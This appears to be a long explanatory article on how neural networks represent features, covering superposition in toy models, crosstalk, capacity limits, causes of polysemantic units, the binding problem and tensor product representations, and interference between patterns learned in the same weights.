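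Thorpe's local code has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. His "semi-local" code has eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, so a red circle activates "red" and "circle". His "highly distributed" code needs only four, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns. Olah argues that the eight-unit and four-unit codes save units in different ways, although the three codes look like successive points on a scale from local to distributed. The eight-unit code uses composition, in which independent features combine to represent an object. The four-unit code uses superposition, in which unrelated items share units and no unit stands for a colour or a shape.

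Generalization comes from composition. If a network with the eight-unit code learns that red things are hot, it changes the connections of the "red" unit, so what it learned also applies to a red triangle that wasn't in its training data. In the four-unit code, a red circle might be 0110 and a red square 1001. These share no active units, so what the network learns about one doesn't transfer to the other. The overlap between chimpanzees and gorillas in Hinton and colleagues' example is also a case of composition, and it is useful because the shared units stand for properties that apes have in common.

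Superposition lets a code use fewer units, but later layers can then do less with it. For a hundred shapes in a hundred colours, a compositional code needs 200 units and a dense code only 14, but a weighted sum of the dense code's units generally cannot pick out everything red. A compositional code has a milder limitation of the same kind. Suppose that a later unit should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. This is easy with the local code but impossible with the eight-unit compositional code, because the totals for the two wanted stimuli add up to the same amount as the totals for the two unwanted ones, so the wanted totals cannot both be higher than the unwanted ones. Hinton and colleagues met the same problem with a unit that had to accept "wig" and "leg" but reject the other two combinations of their first two letters.

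Composition and superposition also compete for the same patterns. Twenty on-off units have about a million patterns. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so twenty units can hold only twenty features. If only one item is ever present, each item needs a single pattern, and the same units can hold about a million items. If at most three features are ever active together, there are enough patterns for 184 features. Counting patterns doesn't show how easily a later layer could read them, but it explains why sparse features leave room for superposition, because patterns that aren't needed for combinations that never occur can be used for other features.

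Thorpe's remaining code, which he called "semi-distributed", mixes the two strategies. Units A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Colours share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape. Early connectionists listed both generalization and efficiency as benefits of distributed codes. According to Olah's analysis, a single code can have some of each, as this one does, but more of one generally means less of the other.

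### A network that learns to pack features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training would produce such a mixture in a network small enough that they could choose the features themselves. The input is a list of *m* feature strengths, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>m</sub>. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a hidden layer of *d* units, where *d* is smaller than *m*, by giving each feature a direction *a*<sub>i</sub>. The hidden activation vector *x* is the sum of these directions weighted by the strengths, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

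The network then tries to recover each strength from *x*. It measures how much of the feature's own direction *x* contains, adds an adjustable constant *b*<sub>i</sub> (the bias), and applies a ReLU:

*z*′<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(*a*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub>).

Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the average of

*I*<sub>1</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*′<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + … + *I*<sub>m</sub>(*z*<sub>m</sub> − *z*′<sub>m</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

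where the importance *I*<sub>i</sub> sets how much an error on feature *i* counts. The hidden units apply no function of their own, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis and only the lengths of the directions and the angles between them matter.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the *d* most important features at right angles and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used twenty features and five hidden units, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network kept the top five. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by placing less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

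In the smallest case, two features share one hidden unit, and each is either on or off, with probability *p* of being on. If their directions are +1 and −1, a positive output means feature 1 is on and a negative output means feature 2 is on. The readout fails only when both are on, because they cancel and it returns zero for each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares this arrangement with one that gives the unit to feature 1 and always outputs zero for feature 2. If the features are equally important, the average error is 2*p*<sup>2</sup> with sharing and *p* without it, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. Sharing requires a ReLU, because the best readout without one explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

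Importance changes the threshold. If errors on feature 1 count once and errors on feature 2 count *I* times, the expected loss is (1 + *I*)*p*<sup>2</sup> when the features share a unit and *Ip* when feature 2 is dropped. Sharing is therefore better than dropping feature 2 if *p* is less than *I*/(1 + *I*). If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is better only when each feature is on less than about 9% of the time. Above that, the network does better to drop feature 2 and give feature 1 the whole unit. If feature 2 is instead ten times as important, the threshold is the same, but feature 1 is the one to drop.

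Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a wide range of importances and sparsities, and found sharp boundaries between dropping the extra feature, packing it and giving it its own dimension. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case without biases and found that when both features are common and important, they can also end up pointing the same way, each with a weight of about 0.7, so the unit holds a blend of the two.

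### The arithmetic of crosstalk

Two hidden units can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so an active feature adds its full strength to its own reading and subtracts half that strength from each of the other two.

| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU | Correct strengths |
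|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

If one feature is active, all the crosstalk is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the recovery is exact. If two are active, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, which the ReLU cannot correct. A strong feature can reduce a weak one's readout to zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and no readout could distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

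The two active features produce the hidden vector (0.5, 0.87), and no other combination produces it if the network never has to represent more than two features at once. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU does not recover the two features from this vector, but a more elaborate readout could work out which two must be present and solve for their strengths. How many features a layer can hold thus depends on the readout.

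With five features in two dimensions, some crosstalk must be positive. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds 0.31 of its strength to each neighbour's reading. A bias of −0.31 would cancel this but also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks had a smaller negative bias, and longer feature vectors that compensated for the lower reading.

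Elhage and colleagues also calculated what share of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. For three vectors of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, each share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the shares add up to two. In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden units, the shares clustered at fractions such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy model.

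Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer gave it a privileged basis, and features lined up with the units. At moderate sparsity, many units held a single feature each. As the features became sparser, more units became polysemantic, and one network could contain both kinds of unit.

In most of these experiments, the features were independent, so all crosstalk was noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that crosstalk can help in toy models with more realistic correlations. If "beach" and "sand" usually occur together, a reading of "sand" that rises a little whenever "beach" is active will usually be right. Arranging directions according to which features occur together produced clusters of related meanings and circular arrangements, both of which researchers have seen in language models. This resembles the 1986 requirement that neighbours have similar effects, since overlap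 is least harmful, and can even help, between features that tend to occur together.

### How sparse is sparse enough

The 1986 and 2022 accounts both require sparsity, but of different kinds. In coarse coding, features that are present together must be far enough apart not to interfere, like two dots at opposite ends of the square. In the toy model with independent features, each feature must be active only rarely.

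Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. If at most *s* of *m* features are active, a suitable compression into about *s* log(*m*/*s*) units is enough to recover them exactly. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265 units, times a constant. The number of units needed grows only with the logarithm of *m*, so for a fixed *s*, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units.

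Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features a network can hold is still limited. If each feature has a fixed chance of being active, adding features also increases the number active at once, so the total can grow only in proportion to the number of units. Up to a constant factor, the formula gives a limit of about 22 features per unit if 1% of features are active at once, and about 145 if 0.1% are.

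They used this result as an upper limit, since their ReLU readout is much weaker than the algorithms of compressed sensing. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent phases of superposition* that the toy model still follows the same formula. They trained it on 10,000 equally common and equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length. Wider networks represented more of the features, and beyond a critical width they represented all of them. Even below that width, the networks represented more features than they had units. The critical width grew in proportion to *E* log(*m*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features. Dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while crosstalk adds less as the network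 gets wider, and the two amounts become comparable at the critical width.

A readout that computes each feature as a single weighted sum, with no ReLU, needs more units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a proof by Garg and colleagues that the number of units required grows roughly with the square of the number of active features if the readout has to work for every allowed combination of features. Compressed sensing avoids this quadratic growth by separately working out which features are active for each input.

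A network has to compute new features as well as store existing ones, and the evidence is more mixed for computation than for storage. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two units, one for positive inputs and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the network shared units among them and still approximated the answers.

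A low error can be misleading, as a later series of experiments described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task had accidentally mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and raised the errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Their network did share its units, using five to seven for each feature, with each unit serving ten to twelve features. With squared errors, the same network had handled half the features and dropped the others.

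### Superposition in language models

The idea that language models superpose features predates the toy model. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed, under a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for its separate meanings. They could recover the vectors for the separate meanings by looking for a sparse combination.

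The evidence for superposition in full networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* is their resemblance to the toy model. For example, units in the first MLP layer of a transformer are often extremely polysemantic, as the toy model predicts when features are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its geometry would.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed a more quantitative link. Neural scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of its size. If *m* directions of length one share *d* dimensions, the average squared overlap between them is at least

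(*m* − *d*) / (*d*(*m* − 1)).

The minimum average squared overlap between feature directions is 1/4 for three features in two dimensions, which spacing them 120 degrees apart achieves. With many more features than dimensions, the minimum approaches 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Crosstalk adds to the loss in proportion to squared overlap, so in that case doubling the width should halve its contribution.

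Liu and colleagues tested this in toy models with an extra training term that pushed every direction towards length one, so that the network had to represent all the features. The loss then fell roughly as 1/*d* for many distributions of feature frequency, unless a few features were far more common than the rest. When the network represented only the most frequent features, how fast the loss fell depended on the distribution.

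They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which turns the last activation vector into predictions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/*d*. After they subtracted a part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the rest fell as *d* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

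The match is good, but it doesn't establish the cause. Some overlap is expected when more than fifty thousand tokens share a space of a few thousand dimensions. The measurements also leave out the intermediate layers, where most research on features takes place. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to reduce the loss in a different way. They also cite another theory that predicts the same inverse relation, in which many parameters do the same job and their independent noise averages out, though they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Guo and colleagues add that the toy model's loss falls as 1/*d* only beyond the critical width. A stronger test would change the amount of crosstalk in a language model while holding its size fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026)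 extends the argument from width to training time, again in a toy model.

### Other causes of polysemantic units

The rotation described earlier can make units polysemantic without superposition, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats superposition as one of several causes of polysemanticity.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that units can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. A network starts with random weights, so each feature matches one unit slightly better than the others, and training strengthens the match. If something in training also favours having few active units, the feature can end up on that unit alone. A penalty on activity can have this effect, and the paper found that noise in the units' outputs can too. But two unrelated features may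 start with the same best unit. With 1,000 features and 1,000 units, the chance is one in a thousand for any given pair, and there are about 500,000 pairs, so about 500 pairs should collide at the start. Ten times as many units would still leave about 50 collisions. Training separates some of these pairs, but there is little pressure to separate two features that almost never occur together, because sharing a unit does little harm to the network's performance.

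A unit may also look polysemantic because researchers have misjudged what it responds to. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that is active both for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river. Standard measures count this as two unrelated concepts in one unit, but the neuron may just respond to the word "bank". To test this, they compared responses to the same word with different meanings and to different words with the same meaning. In models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, responses consistently overlapped more for the same word. Such a neuron is a fairly good local code for a word form, and it counts as polysemantic only if one assumes that it should represent meanings.

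*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that nobody has yet measured how much of a trained network's polysemanticity is due to having too few units for its features, and how much is due to the features being rotated relative to the units or to accidents of training.

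## What happens when several things are active at once

Under the capacity limits in the previous section, a reading is correct if it recovers the strength of every active feature. But a scene or a sentence usually contains several things, each with several properties. A network can recover all of the properties without recording which property belongs to which thing.

### Which x goes with which y

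Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with dots on a plane. One group of units represents a dot's horizontal position, *x*, and another group its vertical position, *y*. A dot at *x* = 2, *y* = 5 activates one unit in each group, and together they locate it. With a second dot at *x* = 6, *y* = 1, the active units are 2 and 6 in the first group and 1 and 5 in the second. Dots at (2, 1) and (6, 5) would activate the same four units, so the active units do not show which *x* goes with which *y*. This is an example of the binding problem.

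The superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity of blended patterns that von der Malsburg described in 1986, is often the binding problem at another level of description. Martin gives an example from Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first learning networks. A network has four units, which stand for a triangle, a square, the upper half of the visual field and the lower half. A triangle above a square activates all four, and so does a square above a triangle. The units are a local code for properties, so it is clear which properties are present, but they are a distributed code for objects in places, because "triangle at the top" is a pattern over two units. In this example, two such patterns have blended. Giving every property its own unit therefore does not solve the binding problem.

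One solution is a conjunctive code, which has a unit for each combination of properties. With ten values of *x* and ten of *y*, this takes 100 units instead of 20, and each further property multiplies the total by its number of values. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, argue that the number grows this fast only if each combination has its own unit. They start with six local units, for three colours and three shapes, and add one unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. This unit turns on for a red circle with a green square but stays off for a red square with a green circle. The six local units respond identically to both scenes in nine such pairs, and the added unit distinguishes the scenes in all nine.

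O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network with 200 hidden units to answer questions about two objects in a four-by-four grid, such as what was in a given place or where one object was relative to the other. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, the network answered correctly about 95% of the time for familiar objects in new places. Many hidden units responded to combinations of object, place and relation, and others to places or object features alone. O'Reilly and Busby did not think such units were enough for the whole cortex, and expected it to also use attention to process one object at a time. Others have proposed that the brain separates objects by timing, so that the "red" and "triangle" neurons fire together at one moment and the "blue" and "square" neurons at another.

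### Recalling lists of words

Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis argued in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that the superposition catastrophe pushes networks towards local codes. They tested this with short-term memory, because remembering a list means keeping several words active together. Their network was recurrent, meaning its hidden units fed back into one another and carried activity from one word to the next. It read a list of words one at a time and then had to activate the output units for all of them at once. Each word had a first consonant, a vowel and a last consonant, with ten choices for each, giving 1,000 possible words.

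As Martin recounts, the network learned more selective units when it was trained on longer lists. With a vocabulary of 30 words, lists of seven and heavily overlapping input patterns, it learned selective units for an average of 21 of the 30 words. With 300 words, its 200 hidden units were too few for each word to have its own, and it learned units for letters instead. The number of letter units rose from none after training on single words to about six after lists of three and about 28 after lists of five or seven.

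Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut had earlier explained how a network could do without such units. In 2006 they trained a recurrent network to recall lists of letters in order, and reported that it did so with distributed patterns superimposed in one hidden layer. They accepted that these blends were ambiguous, but argued that the network learned which sequences were likely and settled on the most likely one that fitted the blend. Bowers and colleagues objected that a bias towards familiar sequences works against anything new, whereas people can repeat "blip, blap" after hearing it once, although neither is a word.

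Bowers and colleagues tested this in a follow-up to the 2014 experiments. The network again had 200 hidden units, but now had to recall the words in order, one at a time. They chose vocabularies of 30 or 300 words from the same 1,000 and used the rest as novel words. They trained some networks on lists of up to nine words until they recalled lists of six familiar words correctly about half the time, roughly as well as people do. They trained others on the same vocabularies one word at a time, so that no two words were active together.

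They then recorded every hidden unit's response to each of the 1,000 words, presented one at a time. A unit's selectivity score for a letter was its lowest activation for any word with that letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. The score is 1 if the unit is fully on for every word with the letter and off for all the others.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of novel words | Letters with a selective unit (score above 0.1) | Letters with a selective unit (score above 0.5) |
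|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | almost none | 0 | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 23 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Too few training words cannot fully explain the failure on novel words, because the same 30 words were enough for 81% accuracy when the network learned them singly. When it learned them in lists, it could recall familiar words together but could no longer handle new ones. Bowers and colleagues concluded that a distributed code could do either but not both. With 300 words, they argued, so many lists fitted each blend that guessing the most likely one stopped working. The network then learned letter units, which also let it recall words it had never seen, since a new word is a new combination of known letters.

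Bowers and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Five further runs of each condition gave the same pattern, with an average of 12.4 units above 0.5 for lists from the large vocabulary and none in the other conditions. A network with only ten hidden units, trained on single words, needed ten million trials and still had no unit above 0.5, so difficulty alone did not produce selective units. Sparsity changed little, since a typical word strongly activated 20% of the hidden units after lists from the small vocabulary and 14% after lists from the large one. They also rebuilt earlier models of the same kind. They found 18 and 12 units above 0.5 in two models that had handled novel syllables, but none in one that had failed on novel letters and none in Botvinick and Plaut's original model.

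This is good evidence that letter units and the recall of new words in lists occur together in these networks. It is weaker evidence that the letter units solve the whole problem. "Bat, cop" and "bap, cot" contain the same letters, so the same letter units would be active for both lists. Some other part of the network's activity must record which letters belong together. The recordings cannot show which part, because Bowers and colleagues recorded responses to one word at a time.

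### Removing single letter units

To test whether the network depended on its letter units, Bowers and colleagues removed each of the 33 units that passed the 0.1 criterion, one at a time, and tested the network on all 1,000 words, again presented singly. Some of these units shared a letter, and 29 of them turned on in response to their letter. If such a unit were the network's only record of its letter, the network without it should fail on every word with that letter and on no others.

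On words with the letter, the network failed 25% of the time on average, compared with almost never on other words. That is a large effect for the loss of one unit in 200, but the network still got words with the letter right most of the time.

The effects of removing single units varied widely and did not follow the selectivity scores. Removing the most selective unit in the network, which scored 0.99 for "i", caused no errors. Removing another unit for "i", which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word with that letter. On average, removing one of the 14 units above the 0.5 criterion caused the predicted failure 16% of the time, compared with 33% for the 15 less selective units.

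Bowers and colleagues suggested that when a unit was removed, a second unit for the same letter sometimes compensated. That may explain some of the eight cases in which removing a unit had no effect, but in four of them, for "j", "n", "x" and "z", the network had no second selective unit. They accepted that the network probably also had a distributed code for "x". They added that no serious theory of grandmother cells predicts that losing a single neuron would erase a word, because a brain would have many copies.

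Each of the other four units turned off when its letter was present. One was active for every word without an "o", and removing it made the network fail on all of those words while it still recalled words with an "o". Removing a similar unit for "v" had nearly the same effect. Bowers and colleagues called these "anything-but" units and did not count them as local codes. A unit with a high score in either direction may therefore help to represent almost everything except the letter it seems to represent.

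Martin takes the partial failures as evidence against separate local codes. A network with a distributed code usually gets only a little worse when it loses a unit, because other units hold some of the same information, but a network with a purely local code loses a thing completely when it loses the only unit for it. An average failure rate of 25% looks more like damage to a distributed code, so Martin regards the selective units as unusually selective members of distributed patterns.

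### Does the pressure always produce selective units?

Martin also repeated the 2014 task, with the same two vocabularies, lists of one, three, five or seven words, and 200 hidden units, but got very different results. In the first experiment, the highest score for any word or letter was 0.26, so no unit reached 0.5. The number of selective units did not increase with list length, even by much looser criteria. It was also lower for the large vocabulary than for the small one, although the risk of ambiguous blends should be greater with more words. These networks still recalled 29% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary without a mistake, compared with about 20% in the original.

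A second experiment followed the original training more closely, with large random starting weights and an update after every list. The highest score rose to 0.47, but list length still made no difference. In a third experiment, Martin used LSTM units, which are recurrent units with gates that control what they keep and forget. These networks recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, yet no unit separated the words containing a given letter from the words without it by any margin. So a network can hold seven words at once and recall them accurately without local codes for words or letters.

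Martin then measured untrained networks. With the same large starting weights, they had about as many selective units for the small vocabulary as the trained networks did, and one unit scored about 0.5. Part of the reason is that each letter occurs in only three of the 30 words, so those three can easily be the words that activate a unit most. Much of the selectivity in Martin's small-vocabulary networks may therefore have little to do with what they learned. This does not explain the original letter units, though, because each letter occurs in 30 of the 300 words, and the untrained networks had almost no letter units for that vocabulary.

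Martin's experiments are not an exact replication. The networks never learned the task with the original optimizer and starting activity, so Martin changed both. Martin also used the 2014 task, which does not require the network to recall novel words, so the experiments did not test the link between letter units and new words. Bowers and colleagues showed that one training procedure produced local codes when many words had to be active together, but Martin showed that networks trained with other procedures can keep many words active without local codes. The superposition catastrophe alone therefore cannot explain selective units in a network or a brain.

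A network seems to need some training on combinations. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani (2022), in *Standard feedforward neural networks with backprop cannot support cognitive superposition*, trained a network with one hidden layer to give the right output for each of five inputs, presented one at a time. They then presented two inputs together, and the right answer was the two outputs combined. The network failed every time, and on average activated only 38% of the output units that should have been on. Vanegdom and colleagues blamed the network's distributed hidden code and a learning algorithm that takes the first solution it reaches. All of Martin's networks for longer lists were trained on several words at once, which probably explains much of the difference.

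### What sparse features solve

A deep network can avoid the superposition catastrophe without giving each feature its own unit, as long as few enough features are active at once for a readout to separate them. A layer with more features than units can then represent "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" together, and later layers can recover all four.

Better recovery does not help with the binding problem. If a layer represents a scene by adding the directions for its properties, a red triangle with a blue square produces exactly the same vector as a blue triangle with a red square, because the order of addition does not change the sum. A wider layer would reduce the crosstalk, and a perfect readout would return the four correct strengths, but neither would distinguish the scenes. The network has to encode in the vector which properties belong together.

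Adding word vectors together also loses word order. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that if a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, as in a simple form of the linear representation hypothesis, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. The same problem arises in arithmetic, logic and computer code, since 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4.

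### Binding by multiplication

In 1990, Smolensky proposed a solution called tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as the words "cats" and "dogs", each in a role, such as subject or object. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, you multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

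Let "cats" be (1, 3), "dogs" (2, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Binding "cats" to the subject role gives the products (1, 1, 3, 3), and binding "dogs" to the object role gives (2, −2, 1, −1). Their sum, (3, −1, 4, 2), represents "cats chase dogs" without the verb, which is the same in "dogs chase cats".

| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | Sum of the filler-role products |
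|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |

The products also let us recover each word exactly. In the first sentence, half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two give (1, 3), or "cats", the subject. Half the differences of the same pairs give (2, 1), or "dogs", the object. This step, called unbinding, uses only weighted sums, so a later layer can easily do it. It is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

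None of the four units here stands for "cats" or for the subject role, so the code is distributed. If every filler and role vector instead had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each product would also have a single 1, giving the conjunctive code with one unit per combination. The same formula therefore covers both the local solution to the binding problem and distributed solutions like O'Reilly and Busby's.

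The price is size, since ten-number fillers and five-number roles give products of fifty numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow a further weighted transformation, which can compress the products into a vector of any length:

*x* = *W*(*f*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>n</sub>) + *b*.

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is a filler, *r*<sub>i</sub> is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and *b* are the same for every input.

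This formula stays fairly close to the linear representation hypothesis. Multiplying it out gives each filler-role pair its own fixed vector, and *x* is the sum of those vectors plus a constant. So the layer still adds up directions, but each direction now stands for a pair such as "cats as subject". The formula also adds a rule for how the directions are related. With 80 nouns that can each be subject or object, there are 160 pairs, but the rule builds all their directions from 80 filler vectors and two role vectors.

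In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue that this rule explains several findings from other methods. One is that differences between vectors often work like analogies. If a network represents lists of digits in this way, subtracting the vector for 3, 1, 0 from the vector for 2, 1, 7 and adding the vector for 3, 5, 0 changes only the second digit, from 1 to 5, and gives the vector for 2, 5, 7. In small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse lists, the vector closest to the result of such a sum was the correct list's 99.2% of the time. Similarly, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum trained to read one property from a layer, does the same job as unbinding when it reads out the subject of a sentence. Zhang and McCoy also built probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches from fitted filler and role vectors, and these worked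 about as well as the usual versions.

### Binding in language models

To test whether trained networks use such a code, McCoy and colleagues fit the formula to a network's activation vectors, replace those vectors with the formula's, and check whether the output is still correct. The researcher has to propose the roles, such as each item's position counted from both ends of a list. The fit then finds the filler vectors, role vectors and constants.

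The first tests used small networks of four architectures, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the substitute vectors gave the correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every architecture and task. The substitutes worked poorly when all letters shared a single role, so that the vector recorded only which letters were present. But a single role was enough for networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order does not matter. These networks therefore bound letters to positions only when the task required it.

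The main test on a large language model used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer. When the replacement vectors used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's. Accuracy was lower when each token's vector held only that token, or when all tokens shared one role.

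They also changed bindings directly. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as a description of the object and added those for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually responded as if the economists had been polite. Moving an adjective worked 98% of the time in one of the grammar tasks, and moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, including changes to words and numbers, the average success rate was about 90%. These edits are stronger evidence than the substitutions because they show that the model's later steps depend on the particular bindings the formula identifies.

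Another possible explanation is that the model has an unrelated direction for every pair, as a very large dictionary might. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it to sentences where "scientist" appears only as an object, then use it to predict the vectors for sentences with "scientist" as the subject. If the directions for pairs had nothing in common, the formula could match the missing words to their places only by chance. Its predictions were well above that level for nearly all of the networks, and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the exception being arithmetic.

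The sentences and problems followed fixed templates, and researchers chose the roles, so a good fit shows that a role scheme is sufficient, but not that the network uses it. For example, positions counted from both ends can stand in for positions counted from the left. The choice of scheme still matters, since a scheme with 729 roles did worse in the small networks than the one with 21. The formula also leaves part of the activity unexplained. When Zhang and McCoy fitted it to three language models' vectors for simple sentences, it accounted for more than 60% of the variation, compared with more than 90% in models built to produce sentence vectors. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the results have this form, not that the networks actually multiply vectors in this way.

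### What a list of active features leaves out

Researchers often describe what a language model represents by listing the dictionary features that are active. If the dictionary has features for "polite", "economists" and "tourists", the list is the same whether the economists or the tourists are polite. The strengths of the features would not distinguish the two cases either, because all three features are fully present in both.

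A dictionary can show the binding if it includes pairs, such as "polite, describing the subject". But the number of entries then grows with the number of words times the number of roles, and a plain list doesn't show that "polite, describing the subject" and "polite, describing the object" share a word. The edits to GPT-OSS rely on that kind of relation between directions.

Some of the missing information may also be at other positions in the text. A language model has a separate vector for each token, so listing the active features token by token, rather than for the whole sentence, preserves word order. McCoy and colleagues compared edits to a word's own vectors with edits to the vectors of every token that should carry a trace of it. Changing only the word's own vectors was almost enough to replace it with another word, but was much less effective for moving it to a different role. In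 GPT-OSS, a word's identity is mostly at its own position, while its place in the structure is spread over other tokens. A list of features for "polite" alone would therefore identify the word but could miss much of the information about whom it describes.

Features that bind properties together may also be hard to recognize. O'Reilly and Busby's extra unit responds to a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle, which share neither colour nor shape. Someone labelling the unit from its strongest responses would probably call it polysemantic and look for a cleaner feature, even though it is the only one of the seven units that shows which colour goes with which shape.

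## How learning one thing disturbs another

Crosstalk between features and ambiguity between blended patterns both arise from things that are active at the same time. Learning can also cause interference between two patterns that never occur together, because the network stores information about both in the same weights.

### Two patterns, one set of weights

Suppose an output unit multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Pattern A is (1, 0) and should produce an output of 1. Pattern B is (0.6, 0.8) and should produce 0. Both patterns have length one, and their overlap, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is 0.6. Training on A alone, starting from weights of zero, gives the weights (1, 0). With these weights, B produces 0.6, although the network was never trained on B.

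The standard learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of its input. To bring B's output down from 0.6 to 0, it subtracts 0.6 times B from the weights, which become (0.64, −0.48). B now produces 0, but A produces 0.64 instead of 1.

In general, let *c* be the overlap and let *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> be the correct outputs. After training on A, the error on B is *t*<sub>B</sub> − *ct*<sub>A</sub>. Correcting it adds that error times B to the weights, which changes A's output by

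*c*(*t*<sub>B</sub> − *ct*<sub>A</sub>).

| Overlap | Output for B before training on B | Output for A after B learns to produce 0 | Output for A after B learns to produce 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.09 |

When B should produce 0, the damage to A grows with the square of the overlap. When B should produce the same output as A, the damage stays small even for very similar patterns, because the network already gives nearly the right answer for B.

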